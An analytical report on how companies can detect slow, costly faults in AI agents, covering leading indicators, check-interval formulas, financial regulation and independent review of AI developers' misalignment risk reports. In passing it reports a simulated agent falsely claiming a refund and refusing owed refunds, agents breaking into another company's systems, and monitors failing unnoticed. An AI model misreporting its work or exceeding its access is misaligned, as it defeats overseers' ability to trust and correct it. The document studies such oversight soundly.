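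Surveys suggest that trouble with agents is common. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% of companies in a global survey by Sinch, which sells messaging services to businesses, had withdrawn an agent that dealt with customers. In a survey by the software company GoTo, IT managers reported that AI mistakes had affected their companies' profits (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Mistakes Already Impacting Business, Say IT Leaders*).

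Neither result measures losses. A company might withdraw an agent because it lost money, annoyed customers or cost too much to run. A withdrawal also means someone noticed a problem, so the 74% can't include companies whose only faulty agent is still running unnoticed. Both sponsors sell software to businesses and have a commercial interest in the subject.

Individuals sometimes notice unexplained costs sooner, because they see each payment. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes coming home from two weeks in Europe to find repeated $5 charges from OpenAI, more than 20 on some days. The journalist had been using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and at first did not know what the charges were for. Twenty charges come to $100 a day, which stands out on a personal card but would be easy to miss on a large company's computing bill.

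Amazon came closer than any other company to blaming an agent when it explained an outage on its shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Amazon, an engineer had acted on wrong advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. According to Fortune, internal documents obtained by CNBC differed from Amazon's account.

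Even on Amazon's account, it is hard to say how much of the outage to attribute to the agent. The agent based its advice on a wiki that someone had left out of date, and the engineer followed that advice. Customers notice an outage within minutes, but if the same advice had led the engineer to set a slightly wrong discount, the site would have kept working and Amazon might never have had to explain the error.

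After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used AI to search more than 7 billion logs for the cause. Fortune (2026) estimated the computing cost of the search at $4 million to $15 million, depending on which chips OpenAI used. This estimate excludes any damage the agents did. Few companies could afford such a search, and it would not be worth the money for a fault that loses $10,000 a day.

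The Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was spending 50 million rupees (roughly half a million dollars) a day on its agents' mistakes. If correct, that would be almost $200 million a year. But the figure comes from a press report, not audited accounts, and OpenAI runs far more agents than most companies.

The lack of disclosed losses may mean that agents have not lost much money yet, either because they work well or because companies still limit what they can spend. Or losses may have occurred but stayed hidden. Before a loss can appear in a filing, the company has to notice it, trace it to an agent, work out the amount and, unless an incident-reporting rule requires disclosure, decide to publish it. Wu reached the second step only by writing a full analysis of every incident, for an assistant with one user.

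Small losses can also go unreported. The invented retailer's pricing fault costs it only 1% of its yearly margin, so managers could probably leave the fault out of the annual report even if they had traced it to the right agent.

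## Whether leading indicators give earlier warning

A company that doesn't want to wait for its accounts can watch a leading indicator instead. For the indicator to be useful, three things have to be true:

1. It moves early, before most of the money has gone.
2. It moves because of the fault, in a direction that someone would recognize as bad.
3. Little else moves it, so a change means something.

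The ratio of stock to weekly sales gives a good early warning at the coffee chain because it nearly triples within a month and nothing else there would explain the rise. The ratio was harder to interpret at Cisco, where deliberate stockpiling also raised it. Some other indicators even improve while the underlying problem gets worse.

### Injury rates at a refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had judged the refinery's safety mainly by its injury rates. The recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, and BP had paid the whole workforce an extra bonus because the rate improved in 2004. Three people died at the site that year, but the rate did not include deaths.

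The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, concluded that the injury rates had given BP a false sense of confidence. Most refinery injuries come from accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, while explosions come from leaks, corrosion and failed equipment. A company can therefore lower its injury rate by preventing falls without making an explosion less likely.

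BP also had a more relevant number, the count of incidents in which oil, gas or other material escaped from equipment. At Texas City that count rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. In 2003 BP's safety staff told a board committee that they would monitor these leaks, but their next annual report to the committee didn't mention them. Managers apparently also combined the figures from different refineries before reporting them to senior management, which made the trend at any one refinery hard to see.

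The leak count was therefore an early warning that nobody acted on. The case is weaker evidence that such counts predict explosions, because it involves one refinery and one explosion, and reported leaks can also rise when staff get better at reporting them.

The Baker panel counted overdue inspections as a leading indicator too, but BP's refineries measured them in different units. Some counted piping systems, and others counted the points where workers measure pipe wall thickness. The Whiting refinery counted both. Between 2003 and 2004, its overdue systems rose from 442 to 881, while its overdue points fell from 68,164 to 60,030. The Cherry Point refinery reported no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004, but BP's auditors found 207 valves, tanks and vessels overdue for inspection there in 2002.

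### Does it matter whether an indicator leads or lags?

The panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators. *Thinking about process safety indicators*, by the sociologist Hopkins (2009), argues instead that BP's injury rates failed because they measured the wrong hazard, and that their timing mattered little. The panel's own main recommendation was a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries from refinery processes.

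Hopkins cares more about whether the events happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. A whole industry can learn from its death rate, but a single site may go years without a death, so its managers have to count something more frequent, such as leaks. He would choose the measure closest to the harm that still happens often enough to count. If a mining industry carried out more safety audits but just as many miners died, nobody would conclude that the mines had become safer.

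His argument applies well to automated agents. Explosions are rare, but a faulty agent can make the same expensive mistake every day. A count of bad coffee orders is strictly a lagging indicator, because each bad order is a loss that has already happened, but it would still give a warning on 2 January.

### Customer satisfaction and later profit

*Are nonfinancial measures leading indicators of financial performance?* (Ittner and Larcker, 1998) examined whether customer satisfaction predicts future profits. It is one of several studies that found positive links between such measures and later financial results, according to *Testing a Business Model Including Nonfinancial Measures in the Homebuilding Industry* (2008).

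A link between a leading indicator and later results across many customers or companies doesn't guarantee a useful warning in any one of them. A summary by Management And Accounting Web of later work by Ittner and Larcker describes a company that aimed for 100% customer satisfaction, then found that completely satisfied customers spent no more than those who were 80% satisfied. A fall in satisfaction from 100% to 80% would have alarmed its managers without reducing sales.

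Ittner and Larcker found that 70% of companies used measures that lacked statistical validity and reliability. Companies that had worked out how their measures should lead to profit earned higher returns, though well-run companies may be more likely to do this.

Customer satisfaction scores are a weak warning of agent faults, because many of these faults please customers. If a retailer's agent mistakenly sells one supplier's goods at cost, satisfaction will probably rise. The scores are more useful for catching an agent that overcharges, since customers may complain while the accounts show a higher profit.

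### When worse search results earned more money

Online companies try out changes with *A/B tests*, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group keeps the old one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

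The bug made users search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were better relative to the search results. Bing's leaders wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by both measures.

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

Queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

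Suppose 100 users each visit ten times a month and search twice per visit, for a total of 2,000 queries. Poor results raise searches per visit to 2.2 and the total to 2,200. If the frustrated users then visit only eight times a month, the total falls to 1,760. Bing has lost 20% of its visits, but queries are down only 12% from the original 2,000. The researchers therefore recommend sessions per user as the key measure, because satisfied users come back more often.

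Sessions per user can be slow to react. When Bing deliberately made its results worse in an experiment, users at first put more effort into their searches and only gradually came back less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of what 26 experts from online platforms and universities know about long-term effects, cites this experiment. It also describes a Facebook test that removed some quality rules from the ranking of posts. After a month, users in the test saw about 0.4% more posts and ads, but after two years they were less active than other users.

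The experts consider it rare for long-run results to reverse short-run ones. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. But the experts found reversals more common in a few areas, including content quality and pricing, and many business agents set prices. The tests also mostly involved changes that someone expected to be improvements, and teams usually stop a test early if it is going very badly. Long-run data on serious faults are therefore scarce, and the agreement rate for them may be lower than 95%.

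An alarm for results that look too good could have caught the Bing bug quickly. In a later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes one that went off a few hours into another Bing test. Such an alarm usually indicates a serious bug, such as recording the same revenue twice, but this time revenue really had risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the US alone. Checking a false alarm like that takes some engineers an afternoon.

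### Predicting the long run from the short run

Instead of trusting one early measure, a company can combine several into a forecast of the outcome it cares about. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, do this in three steps:

1. They take older data in which both the early measures and the final outcome are known, and work out a formula that predicts the outcome from the early measures.
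2. They apply the formula to everyone in a new experiment whose final outcome is still unknown.
3. They compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

They tested this *surrogate index* using nine years of data from a job-training program in Riverside, California. The program raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period.

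| Data used | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's prediction for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| First 12 months | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| First 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

With 18 months of data, the index estimated the effect almost correctly, while assuming that the effect would stay the same overestimated it by more than 80%. With only three months of data, the index's estimate was much too low, and assuming a constant effect gave a closer one. The index saved seven and a half years of waiting, but it needed 18 months of data to do so.

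The method assumes *surrogacy*, meaning that the treatment affects the final outcome only through the early measures. Once you know someone's employment and earnings in the first 18 months, knowing whether they took part in the program must not change the forecast. The older data must also come from a comparable situation.

Advertising shows how this can fail. Suppose a company has learned from informative ads that clicks are often followed by purchases. It then runs a clickbait ad, which gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the index predicts sales that don't happen. Athey and colleagues, who give this example, suggest adding the time people spend on the website to the index, which would probably reduce the error but might not remove it.

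*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) notes that treatments commonly affect the outcome in ways that early measures miss, but the resulting errors may be tolerable. *Estimating long-term treatment effects* tested the surrogate index on nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applied the index in a business and found that its estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

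These tests all involved deliberate changes. An accidental fault is more likely to break the formula, because the company worked it out while everything was running normally. Suppose the coffee chain predicts next quarter's sales partly from the size of its orders, which have always followed demand. After the switch to pounds, orders more than double, so the formula predicts record sales.

The index also needs an untreated comparison group, so somebody has to know that something changed. A chain could use it to assess a planned update installed in half of its shops, but not a supplier's unannounced change to a price list.

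### Five indicators for agent pipelines

No single indicator would catch every fault in an agent pipeline, but several cheap ones would catch different kinds:

| Warning sign | Example of a fault it would catch | Example of a fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new versions of an agent disagree | An update switches the coffee forecast to pounds | A supplier changes its price list, and both versions misread it |
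| Counts or units don't match at a handover | The company pays more refunds than customers requested | A forecast in the right units is far too high, as at Cisco |
| The refund or override rate changes in one segment | An agent overcharges for one supplier's goods | An agent charges too little, and nobody complains |
| An agent gets a planted test case wrong | An agent misreads a price list in a familiar format | A fault occurs in a situation that nobody thought to test |
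| A person finds errors in a random sample | An agent writes a believable report about an invented event | An agent makes one enormous mistake among thousands of good decisions |

The coffee chain could keep running the old forecasting program alongside the new one for a few weeks, without letting it order anything, and compare their forecasts. On 2 January the old program would forecast 100,000 and the new one 220,000, and a person could ask why before the order went out. The best evidence for this method is a single case, in which it exposed AXA Rosenberg's error. A new version is supposed to differ from the old one, so someone has to explain the differences, probably starting with those that involve the most money.

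**Reconciling handovers.** At the coffee chain, comparing the numbers alone would not reveal the error, because the first agent sends 220,000 and the second receives 220,000. The first agent has to send the unit with the number, and the second has to reject the wrong unit. Online experimenters rely on a similar check of counts. When a test should split users equally between two groups, Kohavi and colleagues take clearly unequal groups as a good indication of a bug. Their evidence is practical experience rather than a measurement of how many bugs the check catches. BP's inspection figures show that the method works only if everyone counts the same thing.

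**Refund and override rates.** An override rate is the share of an agent's decisions that staff reverse. Hopkins reports that companies looking for safety indicators track a similar measure, how often workers bypass a safety device, but he gives no figures for how early it gives warning. The case for segmenting refund and override rates is stronger, because segmentation cut the retailer's detection delay from 73 days to about five in the earlier calculation.

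Refund and override rates both need an alarm for falls as well as rises. A low refund rate may mean that an agent is refusing refunds that customers deserve, as happened in the vending simulation, and a low override rate may mean that staff have stopped checking the agent's decisions.

The retailer could plant test cases by giving its pricing agent a made-up price list every morning and checking the result against prices a person has worked out. This would catch a misreading on the first day if the test list had the same format as the real one. Most of the evidence on planted test cases is about testing the monitoring itself, which is how Wu found the 67 idle checks.

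Online companies run *A/A tests*, in which two random groups of users get the same version. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test should find a difference about 5% of the time, and a much higher rate means the measuring system is faulty. Kohavi and colleagues call this their most useful tool for finding problems. But it wouldn't catch the retailer's misread price list, because that error would lower the margin equally in both groups.

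Human readers caught most of the silent failures in Wu's assistant. The retailer's fault affects 1% of decisions, so if a person checks 50 random prices a day against the suppliers' lists, the chance that a day's sample contains at least one wrong price is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The first one turns up after two and a half days on average. Even a reader who overlooks half of the errors would need four and a half days on average, slightly less than the statistical test on segments.

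Sampling works badly for rare faults. If one decision in 10,000 were wrong, the same reader would take about 200 days to find an error. The retailer should also have someone check each of its largest transactions, because an error in one of them can cost more than a year of small errors.

### Indicators that become targets

An indicator may stop working once someone has a reason to improve it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. In Wharton Magazine's *Measuring Non-Financial Assets*, Larcker observes that more and more companies are writing measures such as customer satisfaction into executives' bonus contracts, which gives executives such a reason.

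Hopkins points out that managers can improve an indicator without improving what it measures. If their pay depends on how many people they train, they can shorten the training without lying about anything. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of an online platform that finds users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it starts sending everyone a notification every 7 days. More users are now active on day 7, but activity on day 7 is no longer a good predictor of activity on day 60.

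The best reply is that an indicator loses its value only if a person or program can influence it and has a reason to. The coffee forecast that switched to pounds was not designed to keep the stock ratio low, so the ratio still revealed the fault. A company can preserve this advantage by leaving the indicator out of the agent's instructions and training, and by having a separate team do the counting. Random samples and planted cases are especially hard to manipulate, as long as the agent can't tell which decisions a person will check.

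However, managers can neglect an indicator that doesn't affect anyone's pay. BP left leaks out of its managers' performance contracts, and the number of leaks rose for two years without anyone treating it as urgent. Hopkins therefore supports tying some pay to indicators of this kind, but he prefers counts of failures to counts of activities, because understating a failure requires some dishonesty. The definitions also have to be precise. For example, the Baker panel counted a shorted electrical switch as a fire, but not a burning trash can in an office.

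The need to lie is less of a barrier to misreporting when a language model does the reporting, given that the agent in the vending simulation made a false claim about a refund. A company should therefore count refunds from its payment records instead of asking the agent.

Managers can also turn an indicator into a target without telling the agent. If they try ten versions of a refund agent and keep the one with the fewest complaints, they may pick the one that makes it hardest to complain. Before choosing, they would need to compare the versions in another way, such as by having a person read a fresh sample of each version's refund decisions.

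## How often automated agents should be checked

Reading samples and planting test cases take staff time, so a company has to decide how often to do them. Suppose each check costs c dollars, new faults appear at an average rate of λ a day, and each fault loses r dollars a day until a check finds it. Checks that are T days apart cost c/T a day. A fault can start at any point between two checks, so it runs for T/2 days on average and loses rT/2 dollars. The average cost per day is:

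c/T + λrT/2

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2c/(λr))

Suppose the online retailer has four faults a year that each cost $10,000 a day, and a thorough check costs $2,000. Then λr is about $110 a day, and the best interval between checks is about six days.

| Time between checks | Checks, per day | Losses, per day | Total per day |
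|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | $55 | $2,055 |
| 6 days | $333 | $329 | $662 |
| 12 days | $167 | $658 | $824 |
| 30 days | $67 | $1,644 | $1,711 |
| 91 days | $22 | $4,986 | $5,008 |

Checking every six days instead of every quarter saves the retailer about $1.6 million a year.

The managers can only guess λ, because they can count only the faults they have found, but a bad guess raises costs only modestly. If faults are twice as common as the managers think, their interval is about 40% too long, but it costs only 6% more than the best one. If faults are four times as common, the extra cost is 25%.

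### When six days is the wrong answer

The formula assumes that the retailer stops a fault as soon as a check finds it. The coffee chain took 28 days to correct its software after the investor's question. If the retailer took as long, its average cost would rise by about $3,070 a day, more than four times the $662 it pays for checks and undetected faults together. It would then save much more by letting staff suspend an agent on suspicion than by changing the interval between checks.

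Checks sometimes miss faults. If checks are T days apart and each has a probability p of finding a given fault, the fault runs for T(1/p − 1/2) days on average. When p is 1/2, that average is one and a half intervals, compared with half an interval when every check finds the fault. The best interval then falls to three and a half days, and the cost rises to about $1,150 a day.

That calculation assumes that every check has an independent chance of finding the fault, which is often too optimistic. A person who compares prices with the supplier's list will never find an error in the list itself, however often they look. Suppose one of the retailer's four yearly faults is of this kind and runs for 150 days, until someone notices it in the accounts. That fault costs $1.5 million a year, an average of about $4,100 a day. The best interval for the other three faults is then seven days, slightly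 longer than before. The retailer should spend money on a different kind of check instead of repeating the same one more often.

Faults whose losses grow need a different formula. If a fault loses $100 on its first day, $200 on its second and so on, its total loss grows roughly with the square of its age. If g is the daily increase, the best interval between checks is the cube root of 3c/(λg), or nearly 18 days for four such faults a year. This is longer than six days because the fault starts small. But checking too rarely is worse than checking too often, since doubling the interval raises the total cost by 67% and halving it raises the cost by 42%. With a steady fault, either change raises the cost by 25%.

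Faults also arrive unevenly over the year. At both invented companies, the fault came from a software update. Suppose three of the retailer's four yearly faults arrive with its twelve monthly updates. Checking the day after each update, and every 12 days for the remaining fault, would cost about $480 a day, over a quarter less than checking every six days regardless of updates. This schedule works only if the retailer knows about every update, including any by a model provider.

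If a person might be hiding a fault, the checks should be unpredictable. But with checks at completely random times, a fault lasts an average of one full interval between checks, compared with half an interval when checks are evenly spaced. This raises the retailer's lowest possible cost to about $940 a day.

When losses are very fast, the formula's answer is useless and only a hard limit helps. At Knight Capital's loss rate of about $10 million a minute, and with one such fault every ten years, the formula gives one $2,000 check every 20 minutes of trading. The firm would spend about $10 million a year on checks, and the average fault would still run for ten minutes and lose $100 million. In the formula, one loss of $100 million is also equal to a hundred losses of $1 million, but a firm may not survive the single large one.

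### What regulators require

Regulators have set the tightest deadlines where losses build up fastest. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to have controls that block any order exceeding a preset credit or capital threshold. Brokers must set finer thresholds by sector or security where appropriate, according to Mondaq's summary of the rule. They must review their controls at least once a year, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

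Knight had a certificate of this kind. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC did not accept as confirmation that the controls worked. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Unlike a yearly certificate, that comparison would have exposed the fault almost immediately, because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

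The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, combines checks at several speeds. Investment firms must apply limits before an order goes out, and their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also reconcile their own records with those of exchanges and brokers. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, adds that they must do this in real time when the exchange or broker provides real-time data. Alerts about possible market abuse may take until the next day, and firms must calibrate them to limit both false alarms and missed cases. The standard also requires a yearly self-assessment and a kill function that cancels a firm's outstanding orders, as the list of articles from Better Regulation shows.

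These fast checks are good at catching orders that are too large, too numerous or badly priced. AXA Rosenberg's model recommended ordinary trades in the wrong proportions, so they would probably have passed every check. An assessor might have found the missing conversion during the yearly assessment, but only by looking at the handover between the two programs.

US bank regulators leave the timing to the banks. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that had applied since 2011 (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The old guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year. Under the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, how often a bank monitors a model depends on the type of model, the availability of new data and how much the bank relies on the results. This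 is close to the formula's logic, because a model that matters more to the business usually has a higher r. However, a bank that underestimates a model's importance will also check it too rarely.

Under the new guidance, banks should consider the combined risk from models that depend on one another or share data, which is where the coffee chain's fault occurred. But the guidance doesn't count simple arithmetic or rule-based software as models, so a faulty conversion from pounds to kilograms might not be covered. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for them. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk makes a bank unsafe or breaks the law.

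Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that the law classifies as high-risk to collect and analyze performance data for as long as a system is in use. Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

An agent that orders too much coffee isn't high-risk under the Act, and its owner's lost profit isn't a serious incident. The definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An agent that assesses people's credit can be high-risk, according to the National Law Review, but Article 73 normally won't apply if it only loses the lender money.

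An amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Articles 72 and 73 formally apply already, because they are in Chapter IX and the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

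| Rule | Fastest check | Slowest scheduled check | Must someone notice harm first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Before each order | Yearly review | No |
| RTS 6 | Before each order, then alerts within five seconds | Yearly self-assessment | No |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | No fixed time | No fixed time | No, but banks choose the timing |
| AI Act, Article 72 | No fixed time | No fixed time | No |
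| AI Act, Article 73 | Report within 2 to 15 days | None | Yes |

The reporting period under Article 73 starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, so the rule can shorten the time between discovery and disclosure but not the time it takes to discover the incident. AXA Rosenberg's internal $25,000 rule had the same weakness, though it could have shortened the nine-month delay in disclosure.

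### Leaving it to the accountants

For most companies outside finance, no regulator requires any of this, and many will rely on the controls they already have, which is often sensible. Accountants close the books, staff match invoices with orders, and an auditor reviews the result, all at no extra cost. For small faults this is enough. If an agent has one fault a year and a special check costs $2,000, the formula gives quarterly checks when the fault loses about $175 a day, and less frequent checks when it loses less.

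Financial controls mostly test whether records match. Before paying a supplier, accounts staff typically compare the order, the delivery note and the invoice. At the coffee chain, all three would show the same excessive quantity, so the chain would correctly pay for the excess. Comparing them faster wouldn't help, just as Cisco's daily accounts couldn't identify duplicate orders.

Managers also need to know the size of a fault before deciding it is too small to check for. They could estimate the worst plausible loss from the agent's permissions. An agent that can spend at most $200 a day can't cause an expensive slow fault through its purchases, though it might still drive customers away.

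### Watching every action

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for monitoring agents while they work. Its contributors come from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. They want automated systems that follow an agent's actions and either halt it or call a person when something looks wrong. The need depends on three things:

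- **Stakes:** how much harm a failure could do. An agent with access to financial data needs closer monitoring than one that writes website text.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the action. The report classes payments, deleted records and sent messages as irreversible.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in more complicated ways than one with a fixed routine.

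The strongest consideration in deciding when to check an agent's actions is whether they can be reversed. When an agent can still cancel an order, a check that evening may be good enough. Once it has paid a refund, the company may never get the money back, so the check has to come before the payment. A company can sometimes allow more time for the check by holding payments for a day, but this annoys customers who are owed money.

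Continuous monitoring helps less than it might seem to with faults that show only in statistics, because even a daily test needs several days of data. The retailer's test on 100 segments takes 3.9 days to find the fault if the managers accept one false alarm a month. If investigating a false alarm costs $2,000, the false alarms and the losses before detection come to about $490 a day, compared with $662 a day for scheduled checks every six days. Continuous monitoring therefore saves about $61,000 a year, before the cost of building and running the test.

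With one false alarm a month and four real faults a year, three out of four alarms are false. That is bearable for one agent, but a company with fifty would get about twelve false alarms a week, and the staff who answer them would soon expect every alarm to be false. The managers could limit each agent to one false alarm in ten years, but detection would then take 6.3 days, and the cost per agent would be about $690 a day, slightly more than for scheduled checks.

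The Partnership on AI admits that poorly calibrated monitoring could overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. It also expects that monitoring could cost about as much as running the agents. At the Stockholm café, where the model's fees already equaled or exceeded revenue on many days, such monitoring would have increased the losses. The cost should matter less for an agent that handles large sums, because preventing a single error can save enough to cover months of monitoring.

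A monitor mostly finds the kinds of faults its designers had in mind. In 12 of the first 15 incidents in Wu's personal assistant, nobody had thought to check for the cause. For this reason, the Partnership on AI's report recommends checks before an action, during it and across a series of actions. These layers help if they fail for different reasons, but if they all use the same language model, they may all accept the same plausible mistake, as Claudius and its "CEO" did.

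Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had had a gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, which an AI developer has good reason to watch closely. Testing the monitors, as Wu does, adds to the cost of checking.

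### Limits and staged rollout

A hard limit works without a baseline or forecast, even when nobody understands the fault. Staged rollout applies the same idea to updates. The company gives a new version a small share of the business and expands that share only if nothing goes wrong. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to set limits on a new algorithm's orders, positions and markets before they deploy it.

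If the retailer had applied its faulty pricing update to only 5% of its customers for two weeks, it would have lost $500 a day instead of $10,000, or $7,000 in total. Limiting the rollout this way is well worth it when a fault is expensive.

But the retailer would probably have approved the update. If customers' purchases vary independently, random variation in the pilot group's two-week margin is about $42,000, six times the $7,000 shortfall. The pilot would have limited the loss for two weeks, and then the retailer would have released the fault to everyone. Managers would have had a better chance of noticing the shortfall if they had looked only at the affected supplier, where random variation is about $4,200. Even then, the evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since an update without the fault would produce a shortfall that large by chance about one time in twenty.

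A slow fault can also stay within an agent's limits for years. If managers tighten a limit, more orders are blocked, and the staff who have to approve each one may start doing so without looking. Limits also need to be based on information that doesn't come from the agent. For example, a ban on selling at or below cost wouldn't stop the retailer's fault if the program enforcing the ban took the cost from the agent, which had misread it.

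### Independent reviewers, and what they can see

An outsider can ask questions that an agent's builders didn't think of. In the US bank guidance, this is called *effective challenge*, and reviewers should have enough expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error had the expertise but lacked the influence to get it fixed.

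Reviews are expensive, so companies rarely hold them, and a fault can continue for a long time between them. If an outside review cost $50,000, the retailer's best interval would be 30 days, at a total cost of about $3,300 a day. It would make more sense to keep the cheap checks and bring in an outside reviewer a few times a year to look for what those checks miss.

A review is useful only if a problem would have changed its result. One of the best public tests of this comes from AI safety, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models. Those reports concern catastrophic harm rather than lost margins, but the reviewers faced a similar problem.

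In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering its models up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

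In the formula's terms, they didn't know p, the chance that a review catches a fault. Suppose the retailer's managers think there is a 10% chance that a pricing agent is faulty, and a reviewer finds nothing. If the review would catch 90% of faults, the chance that the agent is faulty falls to about 1%. If it would catch only 30%, the chance falls to about 7%, and the managers have learned little. Without an estimate of p, they can't tell which of these cases applies.

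More frequent reports are not enough by themselves. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and disagreed with the company mainly about how likely its alignment assessment was to detect a real problem. Seven months later, METR still had similar doubts.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for independent review with internal access, since readers of the public report didn't have those examples.

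METR had much more access for a second review, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold is supposed to prevent this kind of disagreement, yet two well-informed organizations with similar evidence disagreed about whether the models had passed it.

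The public didn't get the additional access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence. A retailer's investors would face the same problem if an outside reviewer examined its pricing agents, because the retailer wouldn't want competitors to learn how it sets prices.

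METR also published both reviews late, 97 and 113 days after the date the risk report covered, which is about as slow as a quarterly filing. At $10,000 a day, a fault present on that date would have cost about $1 million before the first review came out. The delay matters more if the systems change quickly. Anthropic's report lists sudden changes in its models' abilities among its limitations, and a review of July's models can't rule out a problem in October's models.

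Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently put a limit on the risk even for the next few months.

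A retailer has an easier job, because someone can work out the correct price. It could plant 20 wrong prices among a reviewer's samples without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer found 18, the managers could put p, the share of errors the reviewer catches, at roughly 90% for errors of that kind. They would still have no estimate for the kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.
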